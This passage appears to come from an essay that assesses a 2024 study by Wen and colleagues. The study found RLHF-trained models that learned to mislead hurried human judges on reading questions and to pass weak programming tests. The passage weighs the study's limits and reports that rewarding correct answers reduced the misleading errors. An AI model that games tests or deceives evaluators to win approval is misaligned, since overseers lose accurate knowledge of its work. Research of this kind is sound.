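The conditions made people easy to fool, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read properly in three minutes. The models were also small, even for 2024. The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because a model rewarded for passing two simple tests will learn to pass simple tests. The reading results are stronger evidence about RLHF, particularly the one that used general chatbot preferences, because developers do train on data like that. The study doesn't show how large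 the effect would be with current models or with judges who have hours to read.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Accuracy then improved, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. So the problem was rewarding approval, not going beyond imitation. The correct answers also came from people: several had answered each reading question with no time limit, and others had written an average of 34 tests for each program. They didn't have to write better prose than the model, but they needed enough time to work out what was true.
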